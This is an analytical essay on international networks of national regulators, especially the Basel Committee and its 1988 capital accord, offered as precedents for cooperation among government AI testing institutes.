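# International networks of national regulators as precedents for cooperation among AI institutes

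## What regulators' networks are, and why AI institutes are compared with them

International regulators' networks are standing forums in which national agencies, such as bank supervisors, medicines authorities and nuclear inspectorates, cooperate directly with their counterparts abroad, without a treaty and mostly without their foreign ministries. Scholars also call them "transgovernmental" or "transnational regulatory" networks. They exist because a regulator's legal authority stops at the national border, while the firms and hazards it deals with regularly cross it. A bank may have branches in dozens of countries. A drug maker sells the same tablet on several continents, a reactor vendor offers one design to several governments, and wind can carry the fallout from a nuclear accident into other countries.

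The best-known early case comes from banking. The legal scholar David Zaring begins *The Globalized Governance of Finance* with two bank failures in 1974. Herstatt Bank, a mid-sized bank in Cologne, traded currencies. It took in Deutschmarks in Frankfurt in the morning and owed dollars in New York about six hours later. On 26 June, German regulators closed it at the end of the German business day, after it had received the Deutschmarks but before it had paid out the dollars. The regulators had all the power they needed, but the way they used it caused foreign exchange markets to seize up around the world. Franklin National Bank of Long Island collapsed after its Italian owner, Michele Sindona, had drained its capital to cover his currency losses. American regulators lacked the information to see how he was using the bank's assets.

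Later in 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, responded by setting up what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a committee of officials from central banks and supervisory agencies. Governments did not respond with a treaty, and Zaring points out that there is still no international financial organisation and no broad treaty that covers financial firms doing business abroad. There is nevertheless a great deal of international financial regulation.

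### Networks, treaty bodies and private standards bodies

In a treaty organisation the members are states, and they join by ratifying a text that binds them under international law. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), for example, works under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its Council adopts technical standards for aviation, and a state whose own rules depart from one of them has a legal duty to notify ICAO of the difference. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has stronger powers in one part of its work. Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept its inspectors, and its board can report a country that breaks its safeguards agreement to the UN Security Council. (A treaty does not make everything binding, though. The IAEA's safety standards for power plants are mostly advice, which states may adopt or leave.)

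A regulators' network has no such powers. Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no formal supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force, so it relies on its members' commitments. Its members are agencies rather than states. They decide by consensus, and each should send a senior official with the authority to commit the agency.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and of bodies such as the Basel Committee. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) is not meant to create any legal rights or obligations (Article 23). Under the articles of association that the FSB (2013) adopted the following January, members may also recuse themselves at any time from an activity or decision that does not fit their own legal or policy framework.

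Regulators' networks, like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), set voluntary standards, but their members have the public power to act on those standards at home. Bank supervisors and medicines agencies, for example, can write or propose rules, inspect firms and withhold licences. ISO is a private body. Its members are national standards institutes, some of them private associations, and the experts who draft its standards come largely from industry. Companies adopt ISO standards because they want to or because their customers insist.

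Zaring describes this as a two-step process. Regulators first agree on a nonbinding international policy, then make binding domestic rules. Zaring calls the whole system "legalish", which seems accurate.

Some networks fit this definition only loosely. Finance ministries sit on the FSB alongside central banks and regulators, and the G20 leaders created it, so politicians are much closer to it than to the Basel Committee. Drug-industry associations are full members of the ICH, the network that writes technical guidelines for medicines. A network can also have legal existence without a treaty. The legal basis of IOSCO, the network of securities regulators, is a 1987 private act of the Quebec legislature together with a headquarters agreement with Spain, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. The ICH became an association under Swiss law in October 2015, according to GMP News' *ICH announces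 organisational changes*. Incorporation of this kind lets an organisation employ staff, hold savings and face claims for unfair dismissal (IOSCO did all three in 2024), but it does not oblige members to adopt a standard.

The following eight networks cover finance, medicines, medical devices, nuclear safety and competition law.

| Network | Year founded | Who sits in it | What it produces | Legal status |
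|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | 1974 | Central banks and bank supervisors | Minimum standards for bank regulation; guidelines | No legal personality; rests on a charter |
| International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) | 1983 | Securities regulators; exchanges and industry bodies as non-voting affiliates | Principles of securities regulation; an agreement on exchanging information | Non-profit organisation under a Quebec act of 1987 |
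| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | 2009 | Finance ministries, central banks, regulators, international bodies | Recommendations, standards, peer reviews | Swiss association since 2013; decisions not binding |
| International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH) | 1990 | Medicines regulators and drug-industry associations | Guidelines on testing and making medicines | Swiss association since 2015 |
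| International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) | 2011 | Medical device regulators | Guidance documents | Voluntary group; no treaty |
| Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) | 1999 | Heads of European nuclear safety authorities | Common safety levels for nuclear plants | Voluntary association; no treaty |
| Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) | 2006 | Nuclear regulators reviewing new reactor designs | Common positions and technical reports on designs | Programme with a secretariat at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency |
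| International Competition Network (ICN) | 2001 | Competition agencies, with outside advisers | Recommended practices; manuals | No legal personality; no permanent secretariat |

Some of these networks existed in an earlier form before the dates given. Marcacci (2013) notes in *IOSCO* that the securities regulators' network began as a Pan-American forum and opened to regulators worldwide in 1983. The FSB succeeded a smaller Financial Stability Forum, and the ICH was a "conference" with no legal form for its first 25 years.

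The networks also differ greatly in size because their members choose whom to admit. The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* page lists 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, the committee considers how important a country's banking sector is to international financial stability when admitting new members. The FSB has 70 member institutions from 25 jurisdictions and 10 international bodies, according to its latest annual financial report (FSB, 2026). IOSCO has regulators from more than 130 jurisdictions, but under its by-laws a national commission applying today can become a full voting member only if it has signed the network's agreement on exchanging information.

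The ICH had 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). To join, a medicines regulator must already apply at least three ICH guidelines, on stability testing, the manufacture of active ingredients and clinical trials, as SBE News (2025) reported when Nigeria's agency joined. Applicants therefore show that they can carry out existing guidelines before they vote on new ones, which partly makes up for the lack of legal obligation.

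Foreign policy can affect regulators' meetings even when foreign ministries don't take part, because the regulators are still state agencies. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks that hosts the Basel Committee's secretariat, has suspended the Russian central bank's access to its meetings. Russian authorities have also agreed not to attend meetings of the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

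### Terms

*Soft law* means written commitments or standards that create no legal obligation under international law. An example is the ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, which drug companies follow when they run trials. In June 2026 the ICH adopted a new annex to it, on trials that draw on a wider range of data sources (Eglovitch, 2026, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*). Soft law commitments are often quite specific. The FSB's charter has no legal effect, but in it member jurisdictions commit to implement international financial standards and to undergo periodic reviews.

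According to *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* (2023), a chapter on how the Committee survived the 2007–2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors use soft law partly because they have no authority to impose binding rules on one another, and partly because it is quicker to write, easier to adapt and open to more technical expertise. The drawback, according to the chapter, is that a country faces no formal legal penalty for departing from a standard.

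*Transposition* means writing an international standard into national law or regulation, which makes it binding on firms. For example, the European Union turned the capital standards that the Basel Committee agreed after the financial crisis into a regulation that banks across the Union must obey. The Committee sets a deadline for transposition. Its standards are minimums, so members may go beyond them. Members that cannot copy a standard literally should aim for the nearest equivalent in substance and outcome.

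In *peer review*, members of a network assess another member's rules or practice against an agreed standard. Members of the Basel Committee, for example, commit to letting other members check whether their domestic rules match what the Committee agreed.

*Reliance* means that a regulator uses another authority's assessment or inspection in its own decision and stays responsible for that decision. A medicines agency in a small country might read a European inspector's report on a factory in India instead of sending its own inspectors, and then decide whether to approve the drug. *Mutual recognition* goes further, because two authorities agree in advance to accept each other's inspections or assessments as equivalent to their own, as the European Union and the United States have done for many inspections of drug factories.

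A firm's *home regulator* is the authority in the country where it is based, and a *host regulator* is the authority in another country where it operates. For a German bank with a branch in New York, the German supervisor is the home regulator and the American authorities are the hosts. The hosts need the home regulator to tell them whether the bank as a whole is sound, and the home regulator needs the hosts to tell it what the branch is doing.

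Finally, a *rule-taker* is a state that applies a network's standard without having had a say in writing it. Many countries outside the Basel Committee's 28 jurisdictions apply its standards, and any that put its capital standards into national law without having helped to shape them are rule-takers.

### The AI institutes

An AI institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a government body that tests advanced AI models and works on how to test them. It mainly uses evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and focuses on frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United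 States met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network is not based on a treaty, and no member can bind another. In its founding *Mission Statement* (2024), the members describe themselves as "technical organisations" and set out what they "plan" and "intend" to do on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, much of it only "as appropriate".

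People compare AI institutes with the older networks because their problems and methods are similar. A company in one country can release a model to users in most others on the same day, so the mismatch between national authority and cross-border activity is at least as great as it was for banks in 1974. The officials who understand the technical side work in national agencies and talk to each other directly. So far they have agreed only on a very soft form of soft law. Zaring, writing about finance, asks whether regulators' networks could or should replace treaties and tribunals in other fields, and AI is an obvious candidate.

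However, the network of AI institutes resembles regulators' networks mainly in form. The members of the Basel Committee already supervised banks when they first met, and they could change what those banks had to do. Most AI institutes have no rules of their own in which to include a testing method agreed with their nine counterparts. Regulators' networks combine several mechanisms: agreeing on standards and making them binding, sharing confidential evidence, involving industry, relying on one another's inspections, reviewing designs jointly, and measuring one another's rules against a common level. Some of these require domestic legal powers, while others may need little more than competent staff and a reason to trust foreign counterparts. Whether a mechanism could carry over to the AI institutes, and on what conditions, therefore has to be judged separately for each one.

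## Why regulators cooperate without a treaty, and when they fail to

In 1974, the year Herstatt failed, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described this sort of cooperation in general terms in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*. They objected to treating a state as a single actor, because parts of a government often deal directly with their counterparts abroad, without close guidance from the cabinet or the president. Personal contacts between officials and conflicts between departments at home both make this easier.

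### The case for networks

The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter (1997) argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the state survives but is "unbundling" into courts, regulators and legislatures, each with its own contacts abroad. *A New World Order* (Slaughter, 2004) went further and presented networks of these bodies as a way to deal with global problems without a central world authority. Such networks are fast and flexible, and their members can keep working on one narrow set of problems for years.

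Slaughter also sees an advantage in having the same officials negotiate the agreement abroad and turn it into a binding rule at home. In a network, the officials who will carry out a rule help write it, while diplomats negotiate a treaty and then hand it to domestic officials who may have had no part in it.

Some of Slaughter's best evidence comes from Kal Raustiala, another legal scholar, whose *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002) studied networks of securities, competition and environmental regulators. He found that regulators in stronger states export their rules and methods to weaker ones. One securities regulator told him that a main result of the foreign contacts of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was to spread the "regulatory gospel" of American securities law. According to Slaughter, the SEC was training hundreds of foreign regulators, and when a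 foreign agency lacked the powers to copy American practice, the SEC generally asked it to get a law passed. American competition officials spent months or years working inside agencies in countries from Poland to New Zealand.

Regulators export their rules partly out of self-interest, since a foreign agency with similar rules extends their reach. Many importers were building a regulatory system from scratch and asked for help. Eastern Europe took its competition law from the European Union rather than the United States.

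Slaughter admits that she cannot support her claims about impact systematically and is generalising from clusters of examples. Most of the examples of export also involve practices that the receiving agency wanted or at least did not mind, so they are weak evidence that a network can get regulators to do something their own industry opposes.

The number of networks also does not show that they are the best tool. Pierre-Hugues Verdier, whose *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) directly challenges Slaughter's view, notes that governments tried and failed to create a global competition regime in the Havana Charter of 1947. For finance, Verdier's *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* (2013) attributes the reliance on networks to an accident of history. The officials who designed the postwar monetary system expected governments to keep tight limits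 on the movement of capital, so they saw no need for an institution to regulate private finance. When the system broke down in the 1970s, bank supervisors faced cross-border problems but had no authority to sign treaties, so they met and wrote standards.

Afterwards, the most influential parties had reasons to leave things as they were. Regulators kept their authority at home, financial firms avoided some costly rules, and the great powers found informal bodies easier to influence. Slaughter reports that the United States favoured a network for competition law because it disagreed with important trading partners and had much to lose in a multilateral negotiation.

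### Two kinds of problem

Verdier's main objection is that domestic law and politics tie regulators to domestic interests and stop them from pursuing the best global policy for its own sake, as he argues on the blog Opinio Juris in a summary of the 2009 article. Leaked voting records from the Basel Committee fit this claim. Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, found that a regulator was more likely to oppose a proposed rule if its country's "national champion" bank opposed it, particularly when the rule would hit that bank unusually hard.

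How much this matters depends on the problem. Suppose that two bank supervisors have to choose a format in which to send each other data. In the table below, the first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

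Country A gets a payoff of 2 if it uses the same format as country B, and nothing if it doesn't. So either format will do, and once both countries have settled on one, neither gains by switching. Game theorists call this a pure coordination problem. It can go wrong only if A and B guess wrongly about each other's choice. A meeting or a published guideline is enough to prevent that, without monitoring or the threat of penalties.

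Now suppose both countries would be safer if all banks held more capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Holding more capital is expensive, so banks under a relaxed rule can take business from banks under a strict one, while still benefiting from the other country's safer banks.

| | B applies the strict rule | B relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| **A applies the strict rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
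| **A relaxes it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Regulators A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B is strict, A gets a payoff of 3 by being strict and 4 by relaxing. If B relaxes, A gets 0 by being strict and 1 by relaxing. A is therefore better off relaxing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both relax and get 1, when both could have had 3 by being strict.

Exchanging information does not solve this problem, because A would relax its rule even if it were certain that B would be strict. A penalty of 2 for relaxing the rule would solve it. A would then get 2 instead of 4 by relaxing against a strict B, and −1 instead of 1 against a relaxed B, so being strict would be the better choice in both cases. A treaty can provide for such a penalty, although states do not always impose it. A regulators' network usually has no means of imposing one.

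Many real disputes fall somewhere between the two tables. In the first table, A might instead get 3 and B 2 when both use format 1, and A 2 and B 3 when both use format 2. Both countries still prefer any common format to none, but each wants its own. This game is called "battle of the sexes", after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Diplomats might settle such a dispute by having A give way here and B give way on an unrelated subject, but securities regulators can only trade concessions on securities regulation. Verdier expects them to weaken the standard until nobody objects, or to adopt the version that the most powerful state prefers.

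The record in finance roughly matches the tables. Verdier lists five things that regulators have tried to achieve together, and thinks they have largely succeeded at two: helping one another with supervision and enforcement, and aligning rules that hindered cross-border business. He finds much less success in raising standards where there is strong resistance at home, as in offshore financial centres, or in keeping capital requirements high for long. The 1988 Basel accord raised capital at first, but he argues that banks gradually won looser treatment from their national regulators. The fifth aim was to stop countries from acting in ways that harm them all, but when an international bank fails, each state often still seizes whatever assets it can for its own creditors.

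### When regulators want a common rule, and whose rule it is

Verdier's tables take each country's interests as given, while the political scientist David Singer examines where a regulator's interests come from. In *Regulating Capital* (2007), Singer treats regulators as agents of their legislatures, which want both a stable financial system and national firms that do well against foreign ones. These goals conflict because a regulator who tightens the rules alone helps stability but puts national firms at a disadvantage. An international standard can avoid that disadvantage by holding foreign competitors to the same rules.

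Regulators should therefore be keenest on a common standard when confidence in financial firms is falling and foreign firms under looser rules are gaining market share. Bank regulators were in this position before the 1988 Basel accord. Securities and insurance regulators never reached a comparable agreement on capital. Singer's account explains well why a regulator might start negotiations, but the foreign regulators whose firms benefit from looser rules also need a reason to agree.

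Beth Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, attributes harmonisation without a treaty to the size of a few markets. When Simmons wrote, the American stock market made up almost half the value of the world's stock markets, and most large foreign banks did business in New York and London. The United States could choose a rule to suit itself and leave other countries to react. Simmons concludes that most of the harmonisation of the 1980s and 1990s was not really "cooperative", because smaller financial centres were adjusting to decisions made elsewhere and might well have preferred that nobody had made them.

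What happens next depends on whether other countries gain by copying the new rule, and on whether the dominant centre suffers if they don't.

| | Dominant centre suffers if others differ | Dominant centre hardly suffers |
|---|---|---|
| **Others gain by copying** | Bank capital: markets do most of the work, and an international body informs and trains | Company accounts: the rule spreads by itself |
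| **Others gain by differing** | Money laundering: political pressure, through a body that watches and punishes | No common rule likely |

Other countries could profit from having different money-laundering rules from the United States. As American reporting rules became tougher, Swiss and Liechtenstein bank secrecy became more attractive to some depositors. In 1988 Congress gave the president power to shut foreign banks out of the American clearing system if they would not record large cash deposits, but this unilateral threat had little effect. The following year the industrial countries set up the Financial Action Task Force, whose members review one another's laws. It could expel a member, and it published a list of uncooperative non-members and urged banks to avoid doing business with them. Turkey, for several years the only member that had not made money laundering a crime, changed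 its laws significantly under pressure from the task force.

So a body without a treaty can punish defection if powerful states want it to. This qualifies Verdier's argument, but it may not reassure small countries.

Simmons and Verdier disagree more sharply about bank capital. Simmons argues that a country gains by copying the strict rule, because foreigners would otherwise see its banks as second-rate, while Verdier argues that it gains by quietly undercutting the rule. Simmons is probably right about adopting the rule and Verdier about applying it. A government can win credit for adopting a well-known rule and still let its supervisors interpret it leniently, as long as outsiders can't easily tell.

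### A standard that never came: investment funds

The 2008 crisis gave regulators strong reasons to write rules for shadow banking, which is bank-like lending and investment that takes place outside banks. In *Why are international standards not set?*, James and Quaglia (2023) asked why the results were so uneven. They compared four cases, using public documents, press reports and twelve interviews with regulators and people in the industry. They attribute the unevenness to conflicts both between major jurisdictions and between the regulators' networks, and argue that lobbyists are most successful when they can exploit such conflicts.

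The clearest failure of cooperation concerns large investment funds. Investors can often withdraw their money on any day, but a fund may hold assets that it cannot sell quickly. If many investors leave at once, the fund has to sell those assets at a loss, and the losses can spread. The United States and the United Kingdom, with EU support, wanted international rules for financial institutions whose collapse would endanger the whole system. The G20 endorsed a plan from the FSB in 2010. In 2014 the FSB and IOSCO began developing a method for identifying such institutions outside banking and insurance, and in 2015 they published a proposal.

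The FSB and IOSCO never finished the method. Central bankers and bank supervisors, who outnumbered the FSB's other members, thought a run on a fund could do the same kind of damage as a run on a bank. The securities regulators in IOSCO thought this misunderstood how funds work. Their chairman, Greg Medcraft, compared using banking tools on asset managers to making "a square peg for a round hole". The fund industry lobbied hard on the same side, and securities regulators told James and Quaglia they had welcomed the help. The two bodies then postponed the method.

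The other three cases came out differently. Both the jurisdictions and the networks were divided over financial services from technology companies such as Google and Alibaba, and they produced only general statements. Securities regulators broadly agreed on money market funds but their countries did not, so IOSCO's 2012 recommendations let each jurisdiction choose how funds should value their assets. Securitisation, the bundling of loans into tradable securities, was the only case in which the jurisdictions and the networks were both united enough to agree on strict capital rules, which they did in 2014. By 2018 the Basel Committee had softened these rules for the safer products, after the EU and the UK pushed to revive their markets.

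The four cases all come from one area of finance, with one for each combination of the two kinds of conflict, so they can illustrate an explanation but hardly test it. Still, the investment funds case is hard to square with either Slaughter's or Verdier's account. Slaughter expects shared expertise to help regulators agree, but here two groups of experts each trusted their own training. The main governments were also on the same side, while Verdier expects trouble to come from conflicting national interests. He could fairly answer that the securities regulators ended up allied with the firms they supervise.

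### Can repeated dealing change the payoffs?

Robert Ahdieh argues in *Coordination and Conflict* (2015) that critics such as Verdier dismiss networks too quickly. A couple may disagree about whether to spend the evening at the ballet or a boxing match, but if the husband expects his wife to go to the ballet, he would rather join her than watch boxing alone. Similarly, regulators may disagree about accounting rules but still want a common set. Once they settle on a set, they will follow it without enforcement. Which set they settle on depends on what they expect one another to choose.

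A network is good at shaping expectations. Over many meetings, members learn who is bluffing and what the others are likely to choose. Ahdieh points to the SEC, which resisted international accounting standards for years but gradually warmed to them as they looked more likely to prevail. This account seems right to me for disputes over *which* rule to adopt, but it doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, and Ahdieh accepts that some payoffs do have that form.

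Repetition can help there too. Suppose that A and B face the capital table every year, and that each stays strict until the other relaxes, then relaxes for good. Staying strict earns 3 every year. Cheating earns 4 once and 1 in every year after that. If a regulator values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, staying strict is worthwhile when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/3.

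That is easy to meet, since a regulator only has to care about next year a third as much as about this one. But it is enough only if the other side notices cheating within a year. If cheating goes unnoticed for five years, the cheating regulator gets 4 in each of them, and *d* has to be at least about 0.8. An official who expects to leave office soon, or whose minister wants growth before an election, may not be that patient. Retaliation is also harder to target in a large group. If one of the Basel Committee's 28 jurisdictions relaxes its rule to punish another, it also hurts the 26 that did nothing wrong.

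Losing reputation could be a more precise punishment, because it affects only the offender. Slaughter suggests that networks should make reputation matter by setting clear criteria for joining and for remaining a member. But this is mostly a plan for what networks could become, and it also depends on members finding out who has cheated.

Zaring offers a more modest defence of networks in *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). He argues that perfect compliance is the wrong standard, since states break treaties too, and that solving coordination problems is valuable in itself. He concedes that the financial networks did very little as the 2008 crisis unfolded and that the G20's political leaders took over. He concludes that networks perhaps deserve qualified praise.

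For AI institutes, agreeing on how to run and report an evaluation is mostly like the data-format table, since each institute gains if it can read the others' results. Agreeing to hold back a home company's frontier model until it passed a test would be more like the capital table, because a country that let its company release early could win customers from the others.

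## How the Basel Committee agreed a common capital rule for banks

In September 1974, three months after German regulators closed Herstatt, a bank ruined by its foreign exchange positions, the Group of Ten governors decided to set up the Basel Committee as a standing committee of supervisors. In their press release, they spoke of exchanging information about banks in international markets and, where appropriate, tightening the rules on foreign exchange positions. The first chairman, George Blunden, described a more ambitious aim, saying "our main objective is to help ensure the solvency and liquidity of banks" (Amrein 2024, *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*). The committee did not write capital rules at first, but the first papers its members circulated included descriptions of their national capital requirements. *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988* (Goodhart 2011)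 notes that the methods differed considerably from country to country.

The Basel Committee first met in February 1975, and by September it had agreed its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), soon known as the Concordat. When a bank has an office abroad, the home and host regulators can each assume that the other is supervising it. The Concordat divided responsibility for branches, subsidiaries and joint ventures between the two, so that no foreign office would escape supervision. The committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992) later described the arrangement as "recommended guidelines for best practice" that each member had undertaken to work towards as its means allowed.

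The Basel Committee's *Principles for the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1983), which replaced the 1975 text, added that supervisors must look at a bank's worldwide business as a whole. Otherwise a parent bank could put $10 million of its capital into a foreign subsidiary, and both could count the same $10 million as capital backing their own loans.

Agreeing the Concordat took seven months. It was mostly a coordination problem, since both regulators gain from knowing who is responsible for what. A common capital rule, which would cost some banks a lot of money, took much longer.

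### The path to the 1988 accord

In 1982 Latin American governments began to have trouble repaying foreign banks. The nine largest American commercial banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil alone, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. Losing about 70% of those loans would have wiped out the banks' capital. The American government wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend the debtors enough to keep paying, and it asked Congress for $8.4 billion to contribute. Congress agreed, but demanded that American banks hold more capital in return.

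The banks objected that they would lose business to foreign competitors, especially Japanese banks, which traditionally held much less capital. Congress therefore linked the higher requirements to an international agreement. This fits Singer's account of regulators who want both stability and competitive national firms, except that in this case Congress took the lead.

In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested to the central bank governors that banks hold capital of at least 5% of their total assets, with no adjustment for risk. The governors rejected the idea, and the committee carried on with technical work. Its members did not agree on what counted as capital, so they compared large international banks under several definitions.

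American regulators then proposed their own risk-based requirements, and their banks made the same complaint about foreign competition. The regulators responded by finding a partner, according to Lichtenstein's *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence* (1988). On 8 January 1987 the American agencies and the Bank of England published a joint proposal. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) reports that the talks had lasted only three months. The proposal contained a common definition of capital and a system of risk weights, and it covered banks' off-balance-sheet commitments. But the American agencies put off their final decision until more countries had joined.

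Japan joined later that year. The rest of the committee now faced a deal that the countries with the most important financial centres had made without them, and negotiations sped up. In December 1987, eleven months after the Anglo-American announcement, the supervisors agreed on a common framework. They published it for comment, and the governors approved the final text in July 1988. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that agreement came only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to rule out leaving things as they were. This is the kind of pressure Simmons describes, and it explains why the governors accepted a capital minimum in 1988 after turning one down in 1984.

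### Stability, or a burden for Japan?

The Basel Committee's 1988 accord, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, had two stated aims: to strengthen the international banking system and to reduce "an existing source of competitive inequality" among international banks. Scholars disagree about which aim mattered.

Oatley and Nabors think American policymakers wanted to move income from Japanese to American banks, and that the accord therefore offered no joint gain. If they are right, the accord did not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because one side was meant to lose.

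However, Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, measured how bank shares responded to the accord and found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63%, while the effect on shareholders of the other banks was not significant. Quillin, writing on how Japan carried out the accord, draws on this result and argues that Japan had a large say in the final draft.

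One clause shows what Japan could gain from membership of the committee. Japanese banks owned many shares bought long ago at far lower prices, and the committee let banks count 45% of such unrealised gains as capital. A bank that had paid ¥100 billion for shares now worth ¥300 billion could therefore count ¥90 billion of its ¥200 billion gain. If the shares fell to ¥200 billion, it could count only ¥45 billion. Japanese banks lost capital in a similar way when the Tokyo stock market fell after 1989. Ito and Sasaki's *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior* found that from 1990 to 1993, banks with lower capital ratios tended to cut lending and issue more subordinated debt, which a bank repays only after its other creditors.

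These findings conflict less than they seem to. Oatley and Nabors mainly explain what the Americans wanted, and Wagster what investors expected before the Tokyo market fell. The American motive looks largely competitive, but stability and competition were hard to separate in practice, because Congress wanted safer banks and the banks would accept the cost only if their rivals paid it too.

### The rule in numbers

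The committee rejected a simple ratio of capital to total assets because it would treat a government bond like a loan to a risky company, and so discourage banks from holding safe assets. Instead, a bank multiplies each asset by a weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%, according to its type, and adds up the results. The total is its risk-weighted assets. The rule is then

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%.

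Take a small bank with assets of $100 million.

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | $50m | 100% | $50m |
| Home mortgages | $30m | 50% | $15m |
| Bonds of OECD governments | $20m | 0% | $0m |
| **Total** | **$100m** | | **$65m** |

The bank needs $5.2 million of capital (8% × $65 million). At least half, $2.6 million, must be core capital ("tier 1"), which is shareholders' money and published reserves. The rest can be supplementary capital ("tier 2"), such as hidden reserves or some subordinated debt.

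Suppose the bank has only $5 million of capital. Its ratio is then 5/65, or 7.7%, which is below the 8% minimum. To reach 8%, it can either raise another $200,000 of capital or replace $2.5 million of company loans with government bonds, which lowers its risk-weighted assets to $62.5 million.

The bank also needs capital for some promises to lend. If it gives a company a two-year credit line of $10 million, half of the unused amount counts as a loan, so the bank needs $400,000 of capital while the whole line is unused. It needs none for an unused 364-day line, because the committee gave commitments of up to one year a weight of zero.

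Many of these numbers were compromises. According to Amrein, the suggested minimum ratio fell from 10% in 1985 to 9% in 1987. Most banks already had ratios between 7 and 10%, so 8% was a fairly comfortable choice. French and Japanese banks were short of capital by the measures under discussion, and British and American banks needed to count subordinated debt to meet the minimum. The Swiss had long accepted hidden reserves as capital. The two tiers accommodated these differences, and each national authority could decide which parts of tier 2 its own banks could count.

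Banks also influenced the weights. Banking associations in all the Group of Ten countries asked the committee to distinguish countries where lending was riskier from those where it was less risky. The committee put members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in the less risky group, together with a few countries that had special lending arrangements with the IMF. The Basel Committee's *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, issued in July 1988, called the distinction "clearly defined, albeit arbitrary". The committee also extended the 50% mortgage weight to rented housing, because few people owned their homes in some member countries. But it refused requests to loosen the definition of capital.

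The committee agreed on the accord without settling every issue. One country wanted to count only core capital, and another wanted the lower risk weight for mortgages to cover other well-secured property loans. Both accepted the accord, which recorded their objections without naming the countries. The accord covered only the risk that borrowers would not repay, and left currency and interest-rate risk to national authorities for the time being. Banks had until the end of 1990 to reach a capital ratio of 7.25% and until the end of 1992 to reach 8%. According to its own history, the committee confirmed in September 1993 that the Group of Ten's banks with significant international business had met the minimum.

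### How banks gamed the weights

The weights were crude. Banks had to hold as much capital against a loan to a company with the best credit rating as against a loan to a heavily indebted start-up. Oatley points out that the start-up paid more interest, so banks had a reason to choose the riskier borrower within each category.

Banks could also remove safe loans from their balance sheets. Suppose $20 million of the small bank's company loans are to very safe firms. The bank bundles these loans into securities, sells them to investors, and buys government bonds with the money. Its risk-weighted assets fall from $65 million to $45 million, so it needs $3.6 million of capital instead of $5.2 million. If it still has $5.2 million, its ratio rises from 8% to 11.6%. Yet its remaining company loans are riskier on average than before, and if it uses the spare capital to make more loans like them,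 the whole bank becomes riskier. Bankers called this "cherry picking". Oatley reports a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used in this sort of arbitrage amounted to more than 25% of the total assets of the ten largest American banks, and close to 50% at several individual banks.

The accord may also have distorted lending between countries. The committee wanted to keep short-term lending between banks cheap, so it gave loans of up to a year to any bank in the world a weight of 20%. Longer loans to banks outside the OECD group had a weight of 100%. A $10 million loan to a bank outside the group required $160,000 of capital if it ran for one year, and $800,000 if it ran for two. The economist Dani Rodrik, quoted in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance*, argues that this encouraged risky short-term borrowing and may have helped to cause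 the Asian financial crisis of 1997. The weights clearly created an incentive for short-term loans, but it is harder to know how much of the borrowing that incentive explains.

The accord still required banks to hold capital that some of them had previously lacked, so these problems don't show that it made banks less safe overall. But the capital ratio became less informative as banks learned how to improve it without reducing their risks.

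### Basel II: letting banks measure their own risks

In 1996 the committee added capital requirements to cover losses on traded assets such as shares and currencies, and for the first time let banks use their own statistical models to calculate the requirements. In June 1999 it proposed replacing the 1988 accord. The new version, Basel II, had three "pillars": minimum capital, a review of each bank by its supervisor, and public disclosure.

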